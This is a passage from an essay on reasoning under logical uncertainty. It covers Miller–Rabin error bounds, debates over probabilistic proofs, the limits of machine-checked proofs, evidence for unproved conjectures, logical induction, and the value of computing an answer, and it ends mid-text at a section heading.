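Referees' error rates are guesses, but mathematicians have proved a limit on the error of one kind of check. The Miller–Rabin test, which Michael Rabin developed from work by Gary Miller, checks whether an odd number n is prime. One round works as follows.

1. Divide n − 1 by 2 repeatedly until an odd number q is left, and call the number of divisions k.
2. Choose a base x at random from 1 to n − 1.
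3. Find the remainder when x to the power q is divided by n. Square this remainder and reduce it in the same way, k − 1 times in all.
4. The number passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of the remainders is n − 1. If it fails, it is certainly composite, meaning that it has smaller factors.

For n = 2,021, n − 1 is 2 × 2 × 505. With base 2, the remainders are 776 and 1,939. Neither is 2,020 and the first is not 1, so 2,021 is composite. The test doesn't find its factors, which are 43 and 47.

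A prime passes with every base, but a composite number can also pass with some bases. Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the bases let a composite number pass. GMP's *Prime Testing*, part of the manual for a software library for arithmetic on large numbers, gives the same limit. This is a worst case, and only two of the 2,020 bases for 2,021 let it pass (1 and 2,020). Each round uses a fresh random base, so the probabilities multiply, and a composite number passes twenty rounds with probability at most 1/4²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³.

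The probability that a number which has passed is composite also depends on how common primes are, and they are much rarer than composite numbers. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers of 1,024 binary digits, this is about one in 710, or one in 355 among odd numbers. An agent that knows only that someone picked an odd number of this size at random should therefore start with odds of 1 to 354 that it is prime. Each round that the number passes multiplies these odds by at least 4.

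| Rounds passed | Chance that a composite passes, at most | Credence that the number is prime, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.00000095 | 99.97% |
| 20 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.99999997% |

After twenty rounds, the odds are at least 3.1 billion to 1 that the number is prime.

In practice the agent shouldn't be quite so sure, because these figures assume that the program works. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the program has a fault that makes it report every number as prime. Then a composite number has at least about a one in a million chance of passing, however many rounds the agent runs. The agent's credence can't rise above about 99.96%, which is slightly less than ten rounds of a perfect program would justify. The rounds use independent bases but share the same program, so to guard against a fault in it the agent needs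 a second program written by somebody else.

The bases can also be a shared source of error if the program doesn't choose them at random. One 397-digit composite number passes the test with every base below 307. The algebra program Maple, which once tried particular bases instead of random ones, reported it as prime.

### Can a test take the place of a proof?

Mathematicians use such tests to choose numbers for encryption, but they don't accept the tests as proofs that the numbers are prime. Fallis looked for an epistemic reason for this, one to do with finding the truth and avoiding error, and found none that satisfied him. He compares Rabin's test with trial division, which counts as a proof and involves dividing n by every number from 2 up to its square root. When n is large, trial division takes far more steps than Rabin's test, so he argues that a mistake is more likely and that Rabin's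 test can be more reliable.

The number of steps is a poor guide to this danger, because most slips in trial division would not make a composite number look prime. Someone testing 2,021 would wrongly call it prime only by getting the division by 43 wrong. Fallis's conclusion still holds, because that single slip is enough, whereas a composite number has to pass every round of Rabin's test to be called prime.

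Fallis also considers whether proofs make errors easier to find later. He mentions two groups of topologists who announced contradictory results. Mathematicians checked both proofs carefully and couldn't find a mistake in either, whereas someone who doubts the result of a Rabin test can try more bases. Mathematicians also can't prefer proofs to probabilistic tests because proofs explain why a theorem is true, since they accept trial division, which explains very little. They might especially dislike being wrong through bad luck, but it is hard to see why bad luck should matter more than carelessness when it is less likely. In a mailing-list message titled *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis said he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish statements confirmed by such tests.

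Easwaran answers that these tests lack a property he calls transferability. An argument is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Suppose an author publishes a number and twenty bases with which it passes. Readers can repeat the arithmetic, but they can't tell whether the author drew the bases at random or searched for twenty that would work. Fixing a standard list of bases in advance doesn't solve the problem, because an author who chooses the number could look for a composite that passes with all of them. The 397-digit number shows that such composites exist even for long lists.

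One response is that readers can choose their own bases and rerun the test. Easwaran replies that this makes the result reproducible, like a laboratory experiment, but that the reader then follows a different series of steps from the author's. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, points out that the same thing happens with ordinary proofs. If a paper states without argument that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals. The author needs to pass on the claim and a method for readers to convince themselves of it, and a recommendation to run the Miller–Rabin test does that.

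How sure an agent should be depends mainly on whether it ran the test itself. If it did, it can use the figures in the table, but if it only read about the test, it has to allow for dishonesty. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that an author with a composite number would have picked bases that let the number pass. Twenty published rounds then count for about as much as five rounds of its own, and it should be only about 74% sure that the number is prime. This fits Easwaran's view that transferability benefits the mathematical community but gives an individual no reason to doubt a test she has run. Fallis later acknowledged, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, that he had considered only the goals of individuals.

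Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, gives a different reason for rejecting the tests. If passing the test lets someone know that n is prime, they can deduce that n would also pass with any base they haven't tried. But this is like knowing before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, and most philosophers deny that anyone can know that from the odds alone. Hamami's argument is about when to use the word "know". It doesn't change how confident anyone should be that n is prime, so someone betting on this should accept the same odds whether or not their confidence counts as knowledge.

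Both sides set aside numerical evidence for conjectures, such as the failure to find a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could say how likely such evidence would be if the conjecture were false, whereas Rabin's theorem puts a definite upper limit on the chance that a composite number passes his test.

### What a machine check leaves open

Easwaran regarded proofs that rely on computers as a borderline case, because readers can inspect the program and any part of its output but can't follow all of it themselves. Referees for the *Annals* spent several years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and the journal accepted only the part that didn't depend on a computer. Hales and his colleagues then wrote the whole proof in a formal language for a program to check, and finished in 2014.

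In a machine-checked proof like this one, a program has verified every step. This removes the errors that referees are most likely to miss, such as a forgotten case or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. It also removes false lemmas that everyone in the field believes, because the program won't accept a lemma without a proof. A false formal statement could still get through if the checking program or the computer has a fault, or if the axioms are inconsistent. Many proof systems keep the risk of a faulty checking program small by having a short core program check every step, and people can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

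The larger remaining question is whether the formal statement means what readers think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 3 and 5. The formal statement should be that for every number N there is such a pair above N. If they leave out "above N", the pair 3 and 5 works for every N, and the program will correctly accept a one-line proof that doesn't show there are infinitely many pairs.

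A statement can also be exactly what its writer intended and still guarantee less than a reader assumes. A machine-checked proof in the HOL system establishes that the Miller–Rabin test detects a number that isn't prime with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵗ, where t sets how much computation the test does. Someone who has heard only that a computer verified the test might expect Rabin's limit, an error probability of at most a quarter per round. With t = 20, the HOL theorem guarantees an error rate of at most about one in a million, which Rabin's limit gives after ten rounds. The theorem also assumes a source of random bits, so anyone who runs the test has to consider separately whether their computer's random numbers are good enough.

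Suppose an agent is practically certain of a formal theorem but only 98% sure that it expresses the intended claim, and would have a credence of 0.5 in the claim if it didn't. Its credence in the claim should be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. Running the checker a thousand more times wouldn't change this, because the remaining doubt is about what the theorem means. The agent would learn more by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, and by testing them on cases where it already knows the answer. For the statement about pairs of primes, it could set N to 100 and check which pair the proof gives. The pair would be 3 and 5, which would reveal the missing condition.

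## What can an agent reasonably believe before it has a proof?

An agent without a proof may still have evidence. For decades, most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody could prove it until November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the primes are spread. It states that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane.

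Without a proof, an agent can still get evidence about a conjecture by checking individual cases, confirming its consequences, estimating how likely it is from a simplified model, or trying to refute it and failing. The value of each kind of evidence depends on a likelihood ratio, as it did for referees and primality tests, but the agent usually has no theorem like Rabin's that bounds how probable the evidence would be if the conjecture were false.

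### Checking cases

Before the proof, computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros on the critical line and none off it, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). A poll could settle almost any question about voters with a tiny fraction of that number, because pollsters draw voters at random. Mathematicians usually check cases in order, starting with the smallest, so the unchecked cases are all larger than the checked ones. Frege, whom MacFie quotes, thought numbers lacked the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere.

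The agent therefore has to consider where the first counterexample would be if there were one. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture about whole numbers. It thinks that if the conjecture is false, there is a 60% chance that the first counterexample is below 10¹⁰, a 5% chance that it is between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², and a 35% chance that it is larger. Checking every number up to 10¹⁰ without finding a counterexample raises the agent's credence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.71. Continuing to 10¹² takes a hundred times as many checks and, if there is still no counterexample, raises the credence only to about 0.74.

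The Mertens conjecture shows that checked cases can be badly misleading. Each whole number scores 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise, it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(n) is the total of the scores from 1 to n. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 and conjectured that M(n) always stays between −√n and √n for n above 1. At a million, for example, M(n) is 212 and the limit is 1,000. Computers have since checked up to 10¹⁶ without finding an exception, and after the first few dozen numbers the total never gets beyond about 57% of the limit. Yet Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Their indirect proof didn't identify an exception, and a later calculation showed only that one exists below a number with about 7 × 10³⁹ digits.

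Random sampling can work better when one counterexample would imply many others. MacFie mentions results of this kind that bear on the four colour theorem. If some map needed five colours, any larger map containing it would too, and almost every sufficiently large map would contain it. Successfully colouring a few large random maps with four colours would then be strong evidence for the theorem, but the maps might have to be too large for anyone to draw.

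### Confirming consequences

George Pólya described patterns of plausible reasoning that mathematicians use before they have a proof. In one of them, a conjecture A implies B, and A becomes more credible when B turns out to be true. If the agent knows that A implies B, conditionalising on B raises its credence in A from c(A) to c(A)/c(B). Confirming a consequence that the agent already expected therefore raises its credence in A only slightly.

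Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask how much a theorem of Yitang Zhang should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, which the conjecture implies. If someone had a credence of 0.9 in the conjecture and 0.95 in Zhang's result before he proved it, their credence in the conjecture should rise to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. If they started with credences of 0.3 and 0.4, it should rise to 0.75.

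This reasoning can also support a false conjecture. The Mertens conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose that in 1980 an agent had a credence of 0.3 in the Mertens conjecture and 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had then proved the Riemann hypothesis, the agent should have become slightly more confident in the Mertens conjecture, which Odlyzko and te Riele refuted in 1985.

The formula also doesn't provide the starting credences. Pólya had another pattern for this, in which a conjecture becomes more credible when a similar one does, but he left what counts as similar to judgment.

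### Presuming independence

An agent can use heuristic arguments to assign an initial probability to a statement it hasn't proved. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes a rule that many such arguments share. If an agent has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how they are related, it multiplies the estimates to get the probability of both. It revises the result if it later notices a connection.

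They use the twin primes as an example.

1. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime.
2. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.
3. But the two are related. Both numbers are odd half the time, whereas independence would give a quarter, so the estimate has to double. Neither is divisible by 3 a third of the time instead of four ninths, so the estimate has to fall by a quarter. Corrections for larger primes are smaller, and all of them together multiply the estimate by about 1.32.
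4. The corrected estimate is about 8,250 pairs. The actual number is 8,169.

The estimate grows without limit as x does, so if the pairs occur independently, there are infinitely many with probability 1. The first two steps also predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability of 1 covers only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the estimate entirely. An agent's credence in the conjecture should therefore be lower than 1.

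Fermat's last theorem shows how such estimates can be useful and how they can fail. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument for the theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam published in 1971, long before Wiles's proof. A simple version treats powers as randomly scattered. There are about N² pairs of numbers a and b between N and 2N. The chance that aᵏ + bᵏ is itself a kth power is roughly 1 in Nᵏ⁻¹, so the expected number of solutions is around N³⁻ᵏ. For fourth powers this is 1/N, which halves each time N doubles, so nearly all the risk of a counterexample is among small numbers, which people can check. For cubes, each doubling of N adds about the same expected number of solutions, so the estimate predicts infinitely many. Mathematicians had known since the eighteenth century that there are none. The estimate fails because it ignores the structure of cubes.

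A heuristic can also answer a question that MacFie takes from the philosopher George Boolos. The logician Kurt Gödel had suggested that checking more cases makes it more probable that, for every n, at least one digit of pi between the nth and the n²th is not zero. Boolos wondered at what n the probability would exceed 0.999. Suppose the digits behave like independent random ones and n starts at 2. For n = 2, only the third decimal lies in between, so the chance of failure is one in ten. For n = 3, five digits would all have to be zero, so the chance is one in 100,000, and failure is far less likely still for larger n. The third decimal of pi is 1, so a single check takes the probability past 0.999. Almost all of this confidence comes from the assumption about the digits rather than from the check.

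For the Mertens conjecture, the heuristic was a better guide than the checked cases, although its reasoning was partly wrong. If the scores of +1 and −1 behaved like coin flips, their total would pass √n repeatedly, so the conjecture would be false. But the total would almost certainly have passed √n many times before 10¹⁶, and it did not. The scores must therefore be related in some way that keeps the total small for a very long time.

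Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability. They call it a heuristic estimator and list six properties it should have, including respecting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments and presuming independence when no argument suggests a connection. They know of no program with all six. A simple estimator can be wrong about even a small logical circuit. In one of their examples, a circuit with three inputs ends by comparing two gates that share an input. Treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47, that the output is 1, but trying all eight combinations of inputs gives 0.25.

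Without an exact rule, people have to judge which arguments are good. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since they had no independent way to tell a convincing argument from a spurious one.

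One reason to expect such arguments to exist is the principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it, which *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. On this view, 12 trillion zeros on one line must have an explanation. But the explanation might hold only up to some enormous height, and the Mertens conjecture shows that this is a real possibility.

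### Beliefs that met a proof in 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17 million lines of code in the formal language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A machine check can leave two doubts, that the checker accepted a false proof or that the proof is of the wrong statement, and the communities addressed both. They checked the proof with several independent programs, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept a false one. They also used two tools to compare the proof's conclusion with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

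A week earlier, another project had used more than 240,000 hours of processor time to prove in Lean that the hypothesis holds for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, called the work impressive engineering but said the result "was never in doubt". People had already checked zeros much higher up, so the project could hardly change anyone's credence in the hypothesis.

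Other standard beliefs turned out to be false. The textbook method for deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero (3SUM) takes about n² steps. Textbook methods for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) take about n³ steps. Computer scientists hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP.

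The evidence for these hypotheses had been mainly that attempts to refute them failed. Decades of work had produced faster methods for both problems but had not lowered the exponents. Researchers had also shown that many other problems were equivalent to finding all shortest paths, in the sense that a substantially faster method for any of them would give one for all. Each failure to find such a method was therefore also a failure to refute the hypothesis. There were also proofs that no method restricted to certain simple operations could do better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that for a related problem, to which both of these reduce, "the evidence seemed good".

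Failed attempts are stronger evidence the more likely they would have been to succeed if success were possible. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis and thinks that, if it were false, researchers would have had a 90% chance of refuting it by now. Their failure to refute it should raise the agent's credence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If they would have had only a 50% chance, the credence should rise to about 0.67.

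In hindsight, the lower figure looks more reasonable for 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities, without success. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, found the algorithm that worked, which adapts techniques from 1981 and 1982. By 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different method that avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. The earlier attempts therefore didn't fail for lack of a short solution. Many researchers probably used the same techniques, so their failures were not independent, like the oversights of referees who trust the same false lemma. The belief that the problem was hopeless may also have discouraged people from looking.

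The refutation should change some related beliefs but not others. Fischer (2026) notes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that the theorems connecting 3SUM to other problems are still correct, but no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard. An agent should keep its credence that a fast method for one of those problems would yield a fast method for 3SUM, but reconsider its credence that those problems have no fast method. It should probably also become a little less sure of hypotheses that the new algorithm doesn't directly affect but that rest on similar evidence, such as the one about how quickly a computer can find values that make a logical formula true.

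### Were people too confident?

These cases can't show whether mathematicians are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the statements in which they have a credence of 0.9 are true. This is partly because few mathematicians recorded numerical credences. Even if they had, one surprise would be weak evidence of poor calibration, since a person with a credence of 0.95 in each of twenty unrelated conjectures should expect one of them to be false.

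The two refuted hypotheses also don't count as two separate mistakes, because the same algorithm refuted both. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a group are true if one remote digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict the digits should have a credence of 0.5 in every sentence. But if a group of a billion turns out to be true, nearly all the sentences the agent has judged so far will be true, and it will look badly calibrated even though its credences were right.

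The settled conjectures are not a random sample either. A single fast algorithm would refute a hypothesis like the one about 3SUM, but nobody knows how to prove that no such algorithm exists for an ordinary computer. So even if 95% of such hypotheses are true, almost all the ones settled in the near future will be false.

How wrong people were also depends on exactly what they believed. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 disproved the belief that no method could lower it at all. But for a list of a billion numbers, it reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, ignoring constant factors, so it has so far given little reason to doubt that 3SUM will remain slow in practice. Still, the cases show that decades of failure, even across many connected problems, can't justify near-certainty when nobody knows how thorough the search has been.

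### Credences as market prices

After judging each kind of evidence separately, an agent still needs a way to combine them all into credences. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a general standard, which they call logical induction. They imagine a market with a share for every sentence in a formal language. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, the agent publishes a new price at which it will buy or sell each share, and that price is its credence in the sentence.

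Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. It could be a program that lists, on day n, every sentence with a proof of at most n characters. An assignment of "true" and "false" to all the sentences remains possible if it makes every theorem so far true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". The remaining assignments resemble Pettigrew's personal possibilities for an agent that has learned only these theorems.

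A trader is a method for deciding each day what to buy from and sell to the agent, given all the prices up to that day. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to decide on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit, counting every day and every assignment still possible on that day. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

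For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and the deductive process emits the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and would lose all of it if the sentence were false. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so by day 110 the trader's profit is $55, and it keeps growing. The trader exploits the market, so the agent's prices violate the criterion.

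A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither A nor B has a proof, but "A or B" does. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process emits "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this forever.

This standard is more forgiving than the traditional Dutch book argument, under which anyone who knew a digit of pi could show the agent was incoherent. A trader that knows one digit can take some money from the agent, but only until the deductive process determines that digit. To exploit the market, the trader needs a pattern it can keep profiting from. The standard is also stricter than Hacking's, because a trader may use any efficient method, including one the agent hasn't thought of.

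Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can meet the criterion. Their algorithm works through a list of all the efficient traders.

1. It gives each trader a budget, so that none can lose more than a fixed amount.
2. Each day it combines the traders into one large trader, including more of them as time goes on and giving each a fixed share, with later ones getting less.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined trader would make almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be, and publishes them as the day's credences.

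If any single trader could gain without bound, the combined trader could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and its losses on the others are bounded. The prices in step 3 prevent the combined trader from gaining without bound, so no single trader can either.

Such prices exist only because a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would profit at any price. If the trader has to move smoothly from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

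### What the prices learn

The criterion implies, among other things, that the price of each sentence eventually settles down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when it is low and selling when it is high. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms and equal 1 for every theorem. An agent that gave every sentence a credence of 0 until it found a proof, then changed it to 1, would also get the theorems right eventually. The more interesting results are about what an agent that meets the criterion believes before it finds a proof.

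One of these is provability induction. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, however long their proofs are, the agent's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n increases. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input at once. Running the program on any particular input proves the claim for that input, though the run might not finish until long after day n. The agent will still come to expect a 0, 1 or 2 each time. If its prices fell below, say, 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 5 cents.

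The agent becomes almost certain that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on the next input, but without a proof that this holds for every input, it never approaches certainty in the general statement. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its credence in any sentence without a proof stays below 1 in the long run. Gaifman had suggested that a good reasoner should approach certainty in a general claim as it sees all the instances verified, but no computable method can do this and also have credences that become coherent in the long run. This is a reason to be cautious about checked instances even without an example of a misleading conjecture.

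The other result is about sequences that look random. Consider a sequence of statements that particular digits of pi are 7, where each digit is too remote for the agent to compute in time. Suppose a tenth of these statements are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the agent's own prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion of true statements. The agent's credence in the nth statement on day n then approaches 0.1. If it stayed near 0.15, a trader could sell a share in each statement for about 15 cents and pay out 10 cents on average. This gives some support to the equal credences of the person in Savage's example, although nobody has proved that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this way.

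### What the criterion leaves open

All these guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether an agent meets the criterion. An agent that has to bet on a digit of pi this afternoon could therefore have any credence and still meet it. We also can't calculate, in general, how long the agent will take to become confident of a theorem. If we could, we could test whether any sentence was provable by checking its price at the calculated time, and Church and Turing's results rule out such a test.

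MacFie argues that it makes little sense to ask for the best credence in a single decidable statement under limited computing power, because a program could have the right answer built in. We can only assess a method for assigning credences to a whole class of questions. He suggests fixing a limit on computing time and choosing the method that, within that limit, is most accurate on average for the kinds of questions that come up in practice. This approach can apply to a finite set of questions, but the result depends on which questions the set includes. For the Riemann hypothesis, it isn't obvious whether the right class is all conjectures in number theory, all famous conjectures or all conjectures with trillions of confirmed cases.

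The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds patterns by trying every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time abysmal, but they hope practical methods could borrow its structure, just as practical methods for combining predictions resemble theoretical ones that no computer could run.

Christiano and colleagues also point out that an agent that meets the criterion would not necessarily raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture on seeing the heuristic argument for it. The agent would learn to trust such arguments only after seeing that their predictions were good. This is arguably how mathematicians came to trust them, but it doesn't explain why the arguments work or which ones to accept. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* continues the search for a direct method, and asks for estimates that look reasonable when judged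 by each argument the estimator has received.

Logical induction assigns credences but doesn't choose actions. Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend a similar approach to choices. Their agent considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and whose recommendations earn at least that much on average. Suppose the agent repeatedly bets on remote digits of pi for a $10 prize. Guessing earns an average of $1, so a hypothesis that predicts $1 would pass the test, while one that predicts $5 would fail. The theory doesn't assume logical omniscience, but its guarantees are again about the long run.

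A logical inductor also does not choose which questions to work on. Its deductive process outputs theorems in a fixed order, regardless of which ones are needed, and there is no obvious way to direct it towards a question on which money depends. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program could choose what to compute, using a logical inductor to estimate which mathematical facts are likely to be relevant. That program would still need a way to compare the benefit of an answer with the resources needed to find it.

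## When is a proof worth what it costs to compute?

An agent should compute an answer when it expects the answer to improve its choice by more than the utility it loses by computing. To calculate the expected improvement, the agent first finds, for each possible answer, the expected utility of the act that would be best if it knew that answer. It averages these utilities, weighting each by its present credence in the answer, and then subtracts the expected utility of the act that is best by its present credences. The difference is called the value of information, or the value of computation when the information comes from calculating or proving.

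Savage's person is betting on a digit of pi for a $10 prize. He has a credence of 0.1 in each possible value, so a guess is worth $1. Computing the digit would guarantee the prize, so the computation is worth up to $9. If it cost $5 instead of $20, he should compute the digit, because he would end up with $5 rather than an expected $1.

The rule also gives partial answers a dollar value. Suppose a cheaper calculation would reveal only whether the digit is odd. Five candidates would remain, so a guess would be worth $2 instead of $1, and the calculation is therefore worth $1. A calculation that reveals only whether the digit is 7 is also worth $1. The answer will probably be no, which barely helps, but a yes would guarantee the prize. In general, when all ten digits are equally likely, a question with k possible answers is worth k − 1 dollars, however it divides the digits.

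Hacking used the rule to work out how much reasoning a bet can justify. His bettor faces a question of binary arithmetic. Each simple bet he could make now is worth 80 cents to him, while betting after he has calculated is worth $2.40 before the cost of calculating. (These figures would fit a bet that wins $2.40 on the right digit and loses 80 cents on the wrong one, for someone who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely.) Calculating first therefore adds $1.60. Each inference costs 25 cents, so he should calculate if he needs six inferences or fewer, since six cost $1.50 and seven cost $1.75. This assumes that he knows in advance how many inferences he needs, as he might for a multiplication, and that he will not fail or stop halfway.

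### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that if an agent conditionalises, getting free information before it chooses never lowers its expected utility, as calculated from its own credences. The agent may still have reason to avoid computing an answer because of the resources this would use, but not because having the answer would make its choice worse in expectation.

To see why, let c(s and e) be the agent's current credence that the state is s and the answer is e, and let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. For each act a and answer e, let g(a, e) be the sum of c(s and e) × u(a, s) over all states s.

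1. If the agent chooses now, it has to choose the same act whatever the answer is. The expected utility of an act a is the sum of g(a, e) over all the answers, and the agent picks the act for which this sum is largest.
2. If the agent first learns that the answer is e, its credence in each state s becomes c(s and e)/c(e). The expected utility of a is then g(a, e)/c(e), so the agent picks the act with the largest g(a, e).
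3. Before it learns the answer, the agent gives e a credence of c(e). Multiplying by c(e) cancels the division in the second step, so learning first has an expected utility equal to the sum, over the answers, of the largest g(a, e) for each.
4. For each answer, the largest g(a, e) is at least as large as the g of the act that the agent would choose now. Adding these up over the answers shows that learning first is at least as good as choosing now.

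For Savage's digit, g is $1 when the guess matches the answer and zero otherwise. Over the ten possible answers, g totals $1 if the guess stays fixed and $10 if it changes to match each answer.

The gain is zero exactly when one act is at least as good as every other under each answer the agent considers possible. This includes when the agent is already certain of the answer.

Before Good, Savage had proved a form of the theorem in his 1954 book, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, as Skyrms recounts in *The Value of Knowledge*. The proof assumes that the agent will conditionalise and then choose the best act, and that finding the answer changes nothing else that matters. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such presuppositions.

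Good's proof also assumes that the agent can list the possible answers in advance, which a mathematician thinking about an unfamiliar problem often can't do. Skyrms extends the theorem to learning with much less structure, including pure thought that may end in a sudden insight. The agent only has to trust its later credences. For example, its credence in a statement, given that it will end up with a credence of 0.7 in it, should be 0.7. Its present credence is then the average of the credences it might end up with. If we plot the expected utility of the best act against the agent's credence, the curve never bends downwards, so moving to a spread of credences with the same average can't lower expected utility on average. The mathematician can therefore calculate what an hour's thought is worth without foreseeing the content of her insight, but she has to judge how far the hour might move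 her credences.

### Proofs that would change no choice

Suppose a programmer has to choose between a slow program that is always correct and a fast one that is correct only if a certain conjecture is true. Compared with the slow program, the fast one saves $1,000 if the conjecture is true and loses $9,000 if it is false. Without a proof, she should use the fast program only if her credence in the conjecture is above 0.9.

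| Credence in the conjecture | Best choice now | Expected saving if she chooses now | Expected saving if she learns the answer first | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | slow | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.5 | slow | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| 0.9 | either | $0 | $900 | $900 |
| 0.99 | fast | $900 | $990 | $90 |
| 0.999 | fast | $990 | $999 | $9 |

Knowing whether the conjecture is true is worth most to her at a credence of 0.9, where she is indifferent between the programs. It is worth less at 0.5, although she is least sure of the conjecture there. At 0.99 she would already use the fast program, and certainty would add only $90.

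We can use the same figures to value weaker evidence. Suppose her credence is 0.5 and she could spend an hour studying heuristic arguments for the conjecture. If she expects to finish with a credence of either 0.3 or 0.7, the hour is worth nothing to this decision, because she would use the slow program in both cases. If she is equally likely to finish at 0.05 or 0.95, the hour is worth $250, because the fast program has an expected saving of $500 at 0.95 and she has a one-in-two chance of finishing there.

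Even a full proof is worthless for a decision it wouldn't change. If the fast program's mistakes were nearly harmless, it might save her $1,000 when the conjecture is true and $200 when it is false. She would then use the program regardless, even though a proof would move her credence from 0.5 to 1. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis was probably worthless in this sense to people choosing a method for practical use, because they would have kept using the textbook method either way.

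Certainty adds very little when a company chooses primes for encryption. Suppose using a composite number by mistake would cost the company $1 million, while replacing a bad number costs almost nothing. If the program is perfect, twenty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test give odds of 3.1 billion to 1 in favor of the number being prime, so a proof would be worth at most about 0.03 cents. If there is a one in a million chance that the program is faulty, the chance that the number is composite rises to about 0.035%, so repeating the test on an independently written program would be worth about $350. After that second test, a proof would again add almost nothing.

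### Does permitting ignorance excuse laziness?

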